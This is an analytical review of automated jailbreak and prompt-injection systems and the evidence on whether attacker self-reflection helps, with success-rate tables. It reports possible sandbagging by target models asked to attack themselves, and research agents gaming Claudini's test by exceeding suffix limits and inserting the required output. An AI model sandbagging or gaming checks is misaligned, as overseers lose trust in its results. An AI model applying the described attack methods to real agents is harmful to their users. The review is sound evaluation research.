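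The call counts leave out preparation, which took 82 calls for AutoRedTeamer and about 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo. Spread over 240 goals, that is less than one extra call per goal for AutoRedTeamer and about 250 for AutoDAN-Turbo. AutoRedTeamer therefore used far fewer calls overall than AutoDAN-Turbo, the other system with a memory, although the 46% figure does not measure this overall difference.

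AutoRedTeamer also started with an advantage, because its toolbox initially held four attacks, including PAIR itself and the expert-written jailbreak in the last row of the table. That jailbreak alone scored 63% on Llama 3.1 70B, higher than PAIR and TAP. AutoRedTeamer scored 75% on the same model with only the four original attacks, 78% with only the attacks its agent had added, and 82% with both. Choosing among several attacks seems to help, since the four original attacks together scored well above the jailbreak alone. But this test varied the contents of the toolbox, so it cannot show how much the memory contributed.

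In another test, AutoRedTeamer received only the names of 314 risk categories and wrote its own requests. Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to 90% of these requests, compared with 21% of those in AIR-Bench, a static test that people had compiled for the same categories. AutoRedTeamer's successful requests were also more varied than PAIR's, which suggests that a larger set of attack methods may reduce mode collapse.

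The table also contains some of the newest figures available for PAIR and TAP. Both still worked on most goals against three of the models, but almost never worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seem to be no comparable results for the leading models of 2026. The original 2023 versions of PAIR and TAP would probably achieve little against the best-defended of these newer models. IRIS may have lost effectiveness even faster, because its authors shared their findings with OpenAI and Anthropic before publication and warned that its prompts might stop working.

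The loops could still be useful with a stronger attacker, since the originals relied on models such as Vicuna 13B. But a newer attacker is not always better. When Chao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the attacker, PAIR's success rate against Vicuna was 69%, compared with 78% when the much smaller Vicuna was the attacker. They suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered.

### Reasoning models with little scaffolding

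Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, used large reasoning models as attackers. These models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Each attacker received a single set of instructions containing the goal, a list of persuasion strategies and advice on dealing with refusals. It then talked to the target for ten turns without a search tree, a library or feedback from a judge.

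The target saw the whole conversation, so an attacker could build up to its request, which PAIR cannot do. Nobody told the attacker whether it was succeeding. Any self-reflection had to happen in its hidden reasoning, based only on the target's replies.

Hagendorff and colleagues tested four attackers on nine targets with 70 goals. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored the replies from 0 to 5, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target. Only a 5, meaning detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success. The attackers succeeded on 68 of the 70 goals, or 97.14%. The researchers reported the same figure when the study appeared in *Nature Communications* in February 2026.

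That rate counts a goal as achieved if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded in any of ten turns, which allows up to 360 replies per goal. The share of individual replies that received the top score ranged from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for requests about cybercrime.

The results also varied widely by target. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply for two of the 70 goals (2.9%). The rate was 33% for Llama 3.1 70B, 34% for o4-mini, 61% for GPT-4o, 71% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The 97.14% figure therefore does not describe the results for either Claude 4 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3.

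The attackers differed nearly as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of goals against at least one target, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 often included its plans in messages to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue after recognizing that it had succeeded. These failures would make a target look safer than it is.

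When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3, the most compliant, gave top-scoring replies to only 4.3% of them. The conversations clearly made a large difference, but the effect of the attackers' reasoning is less clear because the study did not test a conventional model as an attacker with the same instructions. The attackers also mostly used the strategies listed in their instructions and added few of their own.

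Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which models that reason better also become better at breaking down other models' safeguards. The success of DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini fits this idea. But Qwen3 235B, also a large reasoning model, was a poor attacker, so reasoning ability alone does not seem to be enough.

### Comparing results across systems

Any of these trials can show that a target fails, but a low success rate may only mean that the attacker was weak. Liu and colleagues tested two attackers on the same goals against the same model, Llama 2 7B. TAP succeeded on 8.3% of the goals, and AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on up to 36.6%.

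The trials are much less informative about why one attacker does better than another. Their conditions differ in almost every respect, as the results for GPT-4 Turbo and its successor GPT-4o show:

| System | Attacker model | Goals | Limit per goal | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mixtral 8x7B | 100 | 90 queries | Llama Guard | 48% (GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024) |
| TAP | Vicuna 13B | 50 | 10 rounds of up to 40 prompts | GPT-4 | 84% (GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023) |
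| IRIS | The target itself | 50 | 13 queries | A person | 92% (GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Llama 3 70B | 400 | 150 rounds, after building a library | Trained Llama 2 13B | 88.5% (GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023) |
| AutoRedTeamer | Mixtral 8x22B | 240 | 16 model calls on average | GPT-4o | 69% (GPT-4o) |
| Reasoning models | Four models | 70 | 10 turns with each attacker | Three models | 61% (GPT-4o) |

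The last column is not a reliable ranking of the systems, because the same attacker can score very differently in different studies. TAP scored 84% against the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo in its creators' study, but 35.8% against the same version in the study by Liu and colleagues. PAIR's rate fell from 44% to 31.6%, so TAP's lead shrank from 40 percentage points to about four. The two studies used different goals and different judges, and either could account for much of the change. A smaller budget is unlikely to be the reason, since Liu and colleagues report giving the older attackers as many total iterations as their own attacker.

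Even when a study tests several attackers under the same conditions, the attackers differ in more than how they reflect. TAP adds selection, IRIS rewrites the target's answers, and AutoRedTeamer starts with a jailbreak written by an expert. To attribute a gain to self-reflection, a tester would have to keep the attacker model, goals, budget and judge the same and change only the written diagnosis. Chao and colleagues came closest to this when they removed PAIR's assessment, but they tried it with only one attacker and one target, and the difference was six goals in 100.

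## Experiments that isolate what reflection contributes

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working each time. Five independent attempts then have a 41% chance of producing at least one success, because the probability that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Now suppose each failure teaches the attacker enough to add five percentage points to its next chance. The five chances become 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and the probability of at least one success is

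1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70) ≈ 68%

Suppose an attacker that learns from its failures succeeds 10% of the time with one attempt and 68% of the time with up to five. Without learning, five attempts would succeed 41% of the time, so 31 of the 58 added percentage points come from having more attempts and 27 come from learning. Comparing the attacker with a single attempt combines both effects, while comparing it with five independent attempts (best-of-five) isolates the 27 points from learning. An attacker that didn't learn would need 11 attempts to reach 68%, six more than the one that did.

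Reflection can also make an attacker worse. If the attacker keeps varying the same bad idea after each failure, and its chance of success starts at 10% and falls by two points each time, at least one of five attempts will succeed only 27% of the time. Verma's small models had this kind of problem when they copied their own failed programs.

Testers have to run best-of-N rather than calculate it from an average success rate. A 10% average could mean that every goal has a 10% chance, or that one goal in ten always works and the other nine never do. In the second case, five independent attempts still succeed on only 10% of goals. Testers must also decide what to count as the budget, because an attacker that writes a diagnosis after every failure uses more computing power per query than one that just tries again.

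### Sequential and independent queries

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, which OpenAI researchers ran while developing an automated attacker. They used a frozen attacker, whose weights did not change during the test. It was an internal "helpful-only" model, built without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The target was a GPT-5 series model with an instruction from its developer or operator. The attacker had to write a lower-priority message that made the target break that instruction.

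The experiment compared an attacker that made N independent attempts with one that queried the target N times in a row and could see the earlier results. More queries raised the attack success rate in both conditions, but sequential queries achieved a higher rate at the same budget, and the gap widened as the budget increased. The paper shows this result as a curve and gives no figures for the gap.

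This is good evidence that an attacker can learn from its attempts, but the sequential attacker had several advantages besides the chance to reflect. It used a tool that can return the full record of the target's behavior, feedback from judge models, and the probability the target assigned to each piece of its output. Those probabilities can show that an attack is getting closer to working even when the target still refuses. The attacker also had a terminal where it could edit earlier attacks and write code to produce variations.

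An attacker could exploit much of this without explaining why any attempt failed. In one example from the paper, an attacker finds a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities with each query. It has to remember the earlier answers, but it doesn't need to know why the target refused.

Even bare records of success and failure can help a lot. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to choose which five methods to try on each goal from a fixed library of 30 jailbreak methods. One scheduler counts each method's successes and failures on earlier goals and uses these counts to estimate a range of plausible success rates for each method. It then draws a random value from each range and tries the methods in order of those values, highest first. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, favors methods that have worked but occasionally tries those that have had little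 testing.

When the schedulers had no prior information, choosing methods in random order succeeded on 19% of goals against GPT-5.2, and Thompson sampling succeeded on 64%. A language model that ordered the methods from their descriptions, without any feedback, reached 55%. Combining the model's judgment with Thompson sampling's counts gave 61%. This is not clearly better or worse than Thompson sampling alone, because changing the order of the goals moved Thompson sampling's results by two to eight points in the study's tests.

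The language model's judgment was more useful once the researchers added Llama Guard as a defence. All the schedulers began with success rates measured on other goals without the defence, and these rates were now a poor guide. Following these rates without feedback succeeded on 19% of goals, and updating them by Thompson sampling succeeded on 25.4%. Adding the language model's judgment to feedback raised the rate to 34.6%.

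These schedulers learn only between goals and never revise an attack, so they are not direct substitutes for a critic. But they show that an attacker can improve considerably by tracking its past results. A complete test of written reflection would therefore need both a best-of-N control and a control attacker that receives the same feedback but writes no diagnosis.

### Separating the critic from the proposer

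Kang and colleagues come closer to isolating criticism, because they keep the proposer the same and change who diagnoses the failure. Their targets are agents working in simulated applications from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a red-teaming platform with 50 such environments. The tasks involve telecoms, workflow software, customer relationship management (CRM) and code. The attacks are either indirect prompt injections or direct misuse, in which the attacker openly gives the agent the harmful instruction. The judge inspects the state of the environment afterwards, so an attack does not count as a success if the agent agrees to do harm but fails to carry it out.

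The study calls a critic or proposer external if it runs in a separate session from the target. All three roles use the same underlying model, so the comparison is about what each session has in its context. An external critic receives whatever record of the attempt the testing software passes on. When the target acts as the critic, it continues the session in which the attack failed, so it still has its instructions, tool results and, in some systems, its reasoning.

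| Critic | Proposer | Overall ASR | Direct misuse | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Outside | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target | Outside | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |
| Outside | Target | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Using the target as critic raised the overall rate by 5.9 points. The gain was larger for indirect injection (7.4 points) than for direct misuse (2.9 points). Kang and colleagues suggest that indirect attacks depend more on tools, outside content and the state of the environment, which a transcript may not fully convey. When the target was then also used as proposer, the rate fell by 17 points.

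Refusals account for part of that loss. The refusal rate rose from 13.9% of tasks with an outside proposer to 47.8% with the target as proposer, but it varied widely between systems. In the agent framework OpenClaw, GPT-5.1 almost never refused with an outside proposer but refused 84% of tasks when it had to write the attacks itself. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the same model refused only 3.6% of tasks as its own proposer, yet its ASR under direct misuse still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%.

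Kang and colleagues describe this remaining loss as consistent with *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, although they do not claim to know the model's motive. A simpler possible explanation is that the target writes weaker attacks because its context is less suited to the job. An outside proposer works in a session devoted to finding attacks, with a history of earlier attempts, while the target's session is full of material from the task it was doing.

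### What the target's own context adds

To find out what makes the target a good critic, Kang and colleagues removed its reasoning from the session and left the rest of the interaction in place. The proposer remained outside. The ASR fell in all four comparisons:

| Target | Threat | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Indirect | 31% | 17% |
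| GPT-5.1 | Direct | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | Indirect | 82% | 67% |

The losses range from 6 to 17 points, which is the study's most direct evidence that the content of a diagnosis matters. The critic was asked for the same kind of report both times, but its report was more useful when it had more evidence about what had happened. This also fits the earlier finding that models correct errors better when an external source shows them where the errors are.

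A developer testing its own agent can stop a session and ask for a diagnosis, but someone who plants an instruction on a web page cannot do this to a stranger's agent. They would have to run a similar agent privately and hope that it fails for the same reasons.

Testing the missing combination, an outside critic with the target as proposer, would help explain the refusals. The target may refuse because having just written a diagnosis of its own defences makes the purpose of the next attack clear. If so, it might refuse less often when the diagnosis comes from an outside critic. If it instead refuses any request to write an attack while serving a user, an outside diagnosis would make little difference.

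### How far to trust the critic's advantage

Kang and colleagues report results for each target, including a second test on GPT-5.5 that used a selected subset of tasks. The percentages are success rates:

| Target and framework | Threat | Outside critic and proposer | Target as critic only | Target in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | Direct | 42.5 | 43.5 | 38.1 |
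| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | Indirect | 26.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct | 75.7 | 85.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Indirect | 55.5 | 66.1 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Direct | 80.5 | 86.2 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Indirect | 56.8 | 61.4 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct | 56.0 | 63.0 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI Agents SDK | Indirect | 37.8 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
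| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | Direct | 57.4 | 64.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | Indirect | 41.3 | 52.6 | 42.0 |

Using the target as critic with an outside proposer comes first in every row, which is the main reason to take the result seriously. The evidence that the target is a poor proposer is less consistent. On GPT-5.5, only the top arrangement keeps its place, although Kang and colleagues write that the order of all three carries over. In three of the four GPT-5.5 tests, using the target in both roles beat keeping it out of both, and the same happened with Gemini under indirect injection. The 17-point loss comes mostly from GPT-5.1.

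The study's more detailed figures also raise doubts. The table for workflow software repeats the telecoms table exactly, so one of them must be wrong. Workflow software also has the largest reported gain from using the target as critic (22.3 points under direct misuse). For CRM, the researchers report gains of 8.5 points for direct misuse and 6.6 for indirect injection, but their category results do not show these gains. A simple average over the CRM categories and the three systems falls from about 54% to 53% for direct misuse and stays at about 67% for indirect injection. Weighting the categories by size might change these averages slightly, but seems unlikely to produce the reported gains.

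The researchers also omit the attempt budget and the number of tasks, which they list among the details a final version should supply. They do not say whether the results come from one run or several, so it is hard to judge whether the 5.9 points could be due to chance. Most importantly for the value of reflection, every arrangement in the main test includes a critic, so the study compares one source of criticism with another and does not test whether either beats five, ten or twenty independent attempts.

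### Why GPT-4 could play both roles

IRIS used a single model from 2024 as target, critic and proposer and still succeeded on more than 90% of goals, which seems to contradict Kang and colleagues. Some of that success came from rewriting the target's answers, which Kang and colleagues did not do. But prompt refinement alone worked on more than half of the goals, so these models clearly did write attacks on themselves.

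The most likely explanation is that IRIS did not present the task as an attack on the model itself. Ramesh and colleagues showed the model a request and a refusal as if another AI system had refused. In the later study's terms, this is closer to an outside critic and proposer that use the same model as the target. Kang and colleagues' outside roles worked the same way and also did well. The two studies are therefore compatible if a target is a poor proposer because it has to attack from within the session it is defending.

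Differences between models probably matter too. The Claude 3 models resisted IRIS's refinement step in 2024, and developers have since had two more years to train models not to help with attacks. IRIS also needed only harmful text, whereas Kang and colleagues' attacks had to get an agent to complete a harmful action, so a vague or half-hearted proposal was less likely to work.

Ramesh and colleagues have some evidence that a model is especially good at attacking itself. Against GPT-4, prompts that it had refined on itself succeeded on 98% of goals, while prompts from GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on only 76%. Against GPT-4 Turbo, its own prompts succeeded on 92% and GPT-4's on 78%. But the transferred prompts had been revised in response to a different model's refusals, and nobody revised them again for the new target. The difference may therefore reflect the usual advantage of an adaptive attack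 rather than any special knowledge a model has of itself.

### MUZZLE: successes by round of reflection

Another way to estimate the value of reflection is to count how many attacks succeed before the attacker has reflected on any failure. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) report this count in *MUZZLE* for indirect injections against web agents, which operate a browser for a user. They ran all their experiments in a closed network of imitation websites, including a code repository, a forum, a marketplace and a database manager.

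MUZZLE works in three phases:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The system runs the target on a harmless task and records its exchanges with the LLM that controls it. From this record it ranks the parts of the pages where an outsider could place text that the agent would read. It also gives the agent the harmful goal as an ordinary task, to learn what steps the goal requires.
2. **Attack synthesis.** The system puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked location and runs the target again to see where the text appears in the agent's context. It then refines an injected instruction with a version of PAIR, testing each draft on the underlying LLM at that single step.
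3. **Reflection.** The target runs the whole task with the instruction in place. The judge records a success if the agent completes the harmful goal, a partial success if it adopts the goal but does not complete it, and otherwise a failure. It then diagnoses what went wrong, and the system tries again.

MUZZLE's diagnosis is unusually easy to check because the record shows whether the instruction reached the agent. If the agent received the instruction but didn't follow it, the system writes a new one. If the instruction never arrived, or arrived cut short, the system tries the next location. A critic that reads a chatbot's refusal can only infer its cause. Checking the record requires a private copy of the agent whose traffic the attacker can monitor.

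Syros and colleagues tested 11 harmful goals five times each on an agent that used GPT-4o. Adding up their results for the 55 runs gives the following cumulative totals:

| Rounds of reflection | Agent adopted the goal | Agent completed the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 9 |
| 1 | 43 | 14 |
| 2 | 43 | 16 |
| 3 | 43 | 17 |
| 4 | 43 | 17 |
| 5 | 43 | 18 |

Half of the 18 complete successes came from the first instruction, before any reflection on a full run, and five more came after one round. Reflection increased how often the agent completed the harmful goal, but did little to increase how often it adopted the goal, which it had already done in 40 runs at the start.

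Later rounds seem to have been most useful when an attack involved many steps. In two of the 11 goals, the agent had to leave the website it was working on and do damage on another. None of these attacks succeeded at first, but three of the ten runs eventually did, one only after five rounds. Syros and colleagues conclude that refinement is essential for such attacks, though three successes are little evidence for this.

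The totals also lack a best-of-N control, which is needed because retrying alone would produce more successes after more rounds. The first instruction succeeded in 9 of 55 runs, or about 16%. If the other 46 runs had received another independent attempt with the same chance of success, about seven or eight would have succeeded. The first round of reflection produced five successes. Reflection may still have helped, because the remaining runs probably involved harder goals and some ended early when the system ran out of places to put an instruction. The first instruction had also been through the PAIR-style refinement, so the row with no reflection still includes some learning from feedback.

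A separate test turned off the reflection phase and varied the other components on one goal, getting the agent to add an unauthorized collaborator to a code repository. Choosing the location at random never worked. Always using the title of an issue (a problem report in the repository) never worked either, because the instructions were too long for the title field. An unrefined instruction and a fixed template from earlier work failed even in a good location. MUZZLE's chosen location and refined instruction together succeeded in two of five runs.

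The complete system, with reflection, also succeeded in two of five runs on this goal, once after one round of reflection and once after three. The first instruction never worked in these runs but worked twice in the other set of five, so chance alone could account for much of the apparent gain from reflection on any single goal.

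## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own attack programs

In PAIR and TAP, an attacker model writes the prompts but follows a fixed procedure written by people. However often its attacks fail, PAIR still revises one prompt at a time, and TAP still keeps its ten best. AutoRedTeamer automates a little more, since one of its agents writes code for attack methods that it finds in research papers. In 2026, several groups gave a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) control of the procedure itself. The agent revises a program, which then generates the attacks.

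In the PIN example, an attacker like PAIR would respond to the empty reply by writing a different message. A coding agent could instead add a rule to its program so that the program asks for the answer in another form after any empty reply. The rule would then apply to every later goal.

The three main studies of this kind adapt *autoresearch*, a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026, in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. Applied to attacks, the basic loop has five steps:

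1. The agent reads the current program and the results of earlier versions.
2. It forms a hypothesis about why the last version did well or badly.
3. It edits the code to test the hypothesis.
4. A separate test program runs the new version within a fixed budget and scores it.
5. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved and otherwise reverts it.

The fixed budget prevents the agent from raising its score simply by making more attempts.

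### AutoRISE: one editable file

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, applied this loop with black-box access. Their agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, can edit only one file, which contains the prompt templates, the mix of attack techniques, the rules for choosing a target and the order of the steps. The file starts with nine known techniques. Each version runs for 300 seconds, and three models from different companies judge the replies. An attempt succeeds if at least two judges rate the reply as harmful.

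The score combines five numbers between 0 and 1:

S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × diversity + 0.1 × novelty + 0.1 × category coverage + 0.1 × target coverage

Success is the share of individual attempts that work. Diversity measures how much the prompts differ from one another, and novelty is the share of prompts that are not close copies of any from the last three rounds. The coverage terms count the harm categories with at least three successes and the targets with at least one. Suppose an edit raises success from 50% to 55% but lowers novelty from 0.9 to 0.5. The higher success adds 0.03 to the score and the lower novelty subtracts 0.04, so the agent reverts the edit.

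The agent also receives success rates for each technique and target, sample replies, and the judges' reasons, and it keeps notes between rounds. Because the search depends on the judges, the researchers checked them against 1,100 replies that people had labeled. With the first instructions, the judges often counted replies that merely discussed the topic, so only 66.5% of the replies they called harmful actually were. Revised instructions raised this figure to 91.3%.

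To test whether editing code helps, Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of the agent for 30 rounds each against GPT-4.1. The first could change only numerical settings, the second could also add techniques as text templates, and the third could rewrite anything in the file. Their average success rates over the last 13 rounds were 46%, 64% and 79%. The best single rounds of the second and third versions were much closer, at 83% and 85%, so the main benefit of editing code was a more consistent success rate. The researchers ran each version only once, on one target. All three agents could read the same diagnostics, so the comparison measures the effect of what each agent was allowed to change, but not how much its hypotheses contributed.

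The researchers then made two benchmarks of 200 successful prompts each. The agent developed the prompts for AutoRISE-Standard against four moderately resistant models and those for AutoRISE-Frontier against two harder ones, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The table gives success rates on the five models that the agent had not attacked in either run, with the strongest of eight older benchmarks for comparison:

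| Model | JBDistill-Bench | AutoRISE-Standard | AutoRISE-Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | 23.0% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

The headline gain of 17 percentage points is the difference between the first two averages. About 60% of it comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of a model the agent had practised on. Without GPT-4.1-mini, AutoRISE-Standard leads by only 8.5 points (28.0% against 19.5%), and AutoRISE-Frontier does better than both, at about 34%. The paper also reports gains of up to 16 points on frontier models, but these are for the two models the agent developed its attacks against. Even AutoRISE-Frontier reached only 8.5% on GPT-5.2, which the agent had not encountered during development.

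These benchmarks are static tests, although an adaptive search produced them. Individual prompts are also unreliable. When the researchers replayed them, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, though overall success rates stayed stable.

The agent relied on a few techniques even though it was rewarded for diversity. In the Standard run, three of the nine original techniques produced 90% of the successes. In the Frontier run, the original techniques stalled at 1–2%, and two added techniques then produced 97% of the successes. One disguised the request with a cipher, and the other placed many harmless examples before the request. The paper treats both as discoveries by the agent, but the agent's instructions included a list of techniques and hints for frontier models, so it is unclear how much the agent worked out for itself.

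A later system, *RedDarwin* (2026), keeps a population of attack programs instead of a single file. It modifies and recombines these programs, and uses test results to decide whether each new one joins the population.

### Claudini: better search algorithms for white-box attacks

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, gave their agents white-box access and a library of 33 published attack methods. These methods search for a *suffix*, a short string added to the input that makes the model produce a chosen output. The agent does not write suffixes. It writes the algorithm that searches for them, and the test program scores the algorithm by its loss:

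L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the suffix, the tᵢ are the pieces of the chosen output in order, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each piece, given everything before it. The loss falls as the chosen output becomes more likely, and it is zero if the model is certain to produce that output. Because the loss can fall even while every attack is still failing, it gives the agent much more detailed feedback than a judge's yes or no.

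The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that other systems can use to filter out unsafe messages. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The abstract of *Claudini* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, reports that the best new method succeeded on up to 80% of these requests, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. The March version had reported 40% for the best new method and at most 10% for existing ones. Since both figures rose by about 40 points, the measured strength of an attack seems to depend heavily on how testers set it up. A success means only that the filter let the request through, and an attacker would still have to get an answer from the model behind it.

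This test used held-out requests but the same model as in development. For every request, each algorithm searched for a new suffix using the model's gradients and, in the March version, 300 times as much computation as a development run. The result is good evidence that the algorithms work on new requests to a model they were developed on. It does not show that a finished suffix would work on another request or another model.

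A second experiment tested whether the attack algorithms transfer to other models. Agents developed the algorithms on a task unrelated to safety, forcing small models to output random strings. The researchers then ran them on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, with 50 new instructions. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best methods from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter version, they succeeded 84% and 92% of the time, respectively. Again, the algorithms transferred, but they had to run a new search using the target's gradients.

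The Claude-designed methods transferred less consistently on the random strings. Averaged over five models, the best of them had a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned existing method. On Llama 2 7B, however, the best existing method had the lower loss, 3.05 compared with 3.97, even though the agent had used this model during development. An existing method also had the lowest loss on Gemma 2 2B, which the agent had not used.

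Panfilov and colleagues also checked whether ordinary tuning could have produced the same gains. They ran Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, for 100 trials on each of 25 existing methods. Claude beat Optuna's best result by its sixth experiment and eventually reached a loss more than ten times lower. This is a stronger control than a single attempt, but Optuna could only change settings, while Claude could rewrite the code. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of Claude's advantage came from reading past results and how much came from having more kinds of edits available.

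Most of Claude's versions changed only settings. Its larger improvements mainly combined published methods, and Kimi independently arrived at the same combination with different settings. The researchers found no fundamentally new kind of attack. They regard their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, because their set-up made the agent run a complete attack each time and gave it little chance to explore half-formed ideas.

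### Agent Hacks Agents: testing the explanation

An attack program records what worked but not necessarily why. If it fails against an updated target, a tester cannot tell whether the update removed the weakness or only broke that particular attack. The AHA system in *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) stores explanations instead. Each one names a weakness, the condition that enables it, and an observation that would disprove the explanation.

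AHA commits to an explanation before it writes the attack, so it cannot invent one afterwards to fit the result. After the attempt, another part of AHA, which runs on the same underlying model, compares the record with the explanation and marks it as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. AHA keeps an explanation for later use if it has at least three confirmations, including one from a successful attack, and if

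(confirmations + 1) / (confirmations + falsifications + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations and one falsification give 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. A second falsification lowers the value to 4/7, or 0.57, and the explanation fails.

The targets were two production coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each ran MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of its maker's own models. The attacker could see the task, the tools and the target's behavior, but not the model's weights or private instructions. All attacks ran in isolated containers. The researchers turned off the prompts that ask Claude Code users to approve actions, so the results describe an unsupervised agent and may overstate the risk to someone who reads those prompts.

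The search produced 117 explanations in eight families. The largest family is false claims of authorization, which appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. The next largest is harmful acts split into steps that each look harmless.

In the final test, AHA could make only one attack attempt on each new task, and it succeeded on 47.0% of tasks on average. The strongest of the five other search methods, an adapted version of AutoRISE, reached 32.8%. The attacks that came with the three benchmarks, replayed without any search, averaged 37.0%, which was ten points below AHA but higher than all five other search methods.

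AHA also used stronger models for its research, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the rival methods generated their attacks with Qwen 3.7 Max. When Mao and colleagues reran AHA with Qwen on one target, it tied with the best rival on one benchmark at 70%, then led 34% to 23% on the second and 53% to 52% on the third. This comparison left out AutoRISE, which had scored 56% on the third benchmark against the same target.

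The evidence for the explanations themselves is better. Removing the observation that could disprove each explanation lowered average success by 13.4 points, with drops for both agents on all three benchmarks. AHA also has an auditor that reviews the collected explanations every ten rounds. In one setting, removing the auditor lowered success by less than two points during the search but by 17.8 points on new tasks. An attacker can therefore appear to learn well while collecting lessons that apply only to the cases it has already seen.

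The researchers also used the explanations to write patches, such as a check for authorization before a privileged action. On one benchmark, the patches together lowered the attack success rate from about 76% to 35%, 14 points below the rate with the best general-purpose filter. But this test replayed old attacks without letting AHA revise them in response to the patches, so 35% may be too low an estimate.

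### Should defences have to survive automated search?

Panfilov and colleagues propose that every new defence should have to withstand automated search of this kind, and that nobody should accept claims of robustness for a defence that cannot. The proposal extends the case for adaptive attacks. Its main attraction is that an agent can adapt an attack to a new defence without weeks of work by an expert, which removes an excuse for weak testing. The lack of new ideas in *Claudini* supports the argument, because if an agent can break a defence by recombining published methods, a capable human attacker could probably do so too.

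Cost is a moderate obstacle. The two AutoRISE runs took about 15 hours and \$116 in model fees, with no GPUs. The *Claudini* agents ran on subscriptions priced at \$20 to \$200, but each run also used five A100 GPUs, and the final tests on the larger models needed newer GPUs. With GPT-5.5, experiments averaged about 19 minutes, so 100 would take about 32 hours. A company and many university groups could afford this, though someone also has to supervise the agent.

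A harder problem is that how demanding the standard is depends on the agent. On random strings for Qwen 2.5 7B, the best methods from Claude and Kimi had losses of 0.26 and 0.24 on held-out strings. The best legitimate method from GPT-5.5 had a loss of 2.10, and GLM-5.1's had 3.64, which was worse than the 2.45 of a tuned existing method. A defence might therefore survive a search by GLM-5.1 but fail against one by Claude. A usable standard would have to specify the agent, the budget and the starting methods, and testers would have to update it as agents improve.

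The *Claudini* form of the test also needs white-box access. A developer can run it on its own model, but outside researchers can run it only on open-weight models, so they could not use it to check a company's claims about a closed model. Black-box search is an alternative, as AutoRISE shows, but it provides weaker feedback. If nearly every attack fails, as happened early in the Frontier run, the agent has few successes to learn from. A defence may therefore survive such a search only because the attacker had too little information to improve its attacks.

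Agents may also exploit the test instead of improving the attack. After about 95 versions in the first safeguard run, Claude began searching for lucky random starting points, exceeding the permitted suffix length and starting from suffixes found in earlier runs. The loss fell from 1.188 to 0.028, but the attacks did not improve on held-out requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut, which was to include the required output in the input. In another run, GPT-5.5 detected that Claude was using the same GPUs and tried to build on Claude's solutions.

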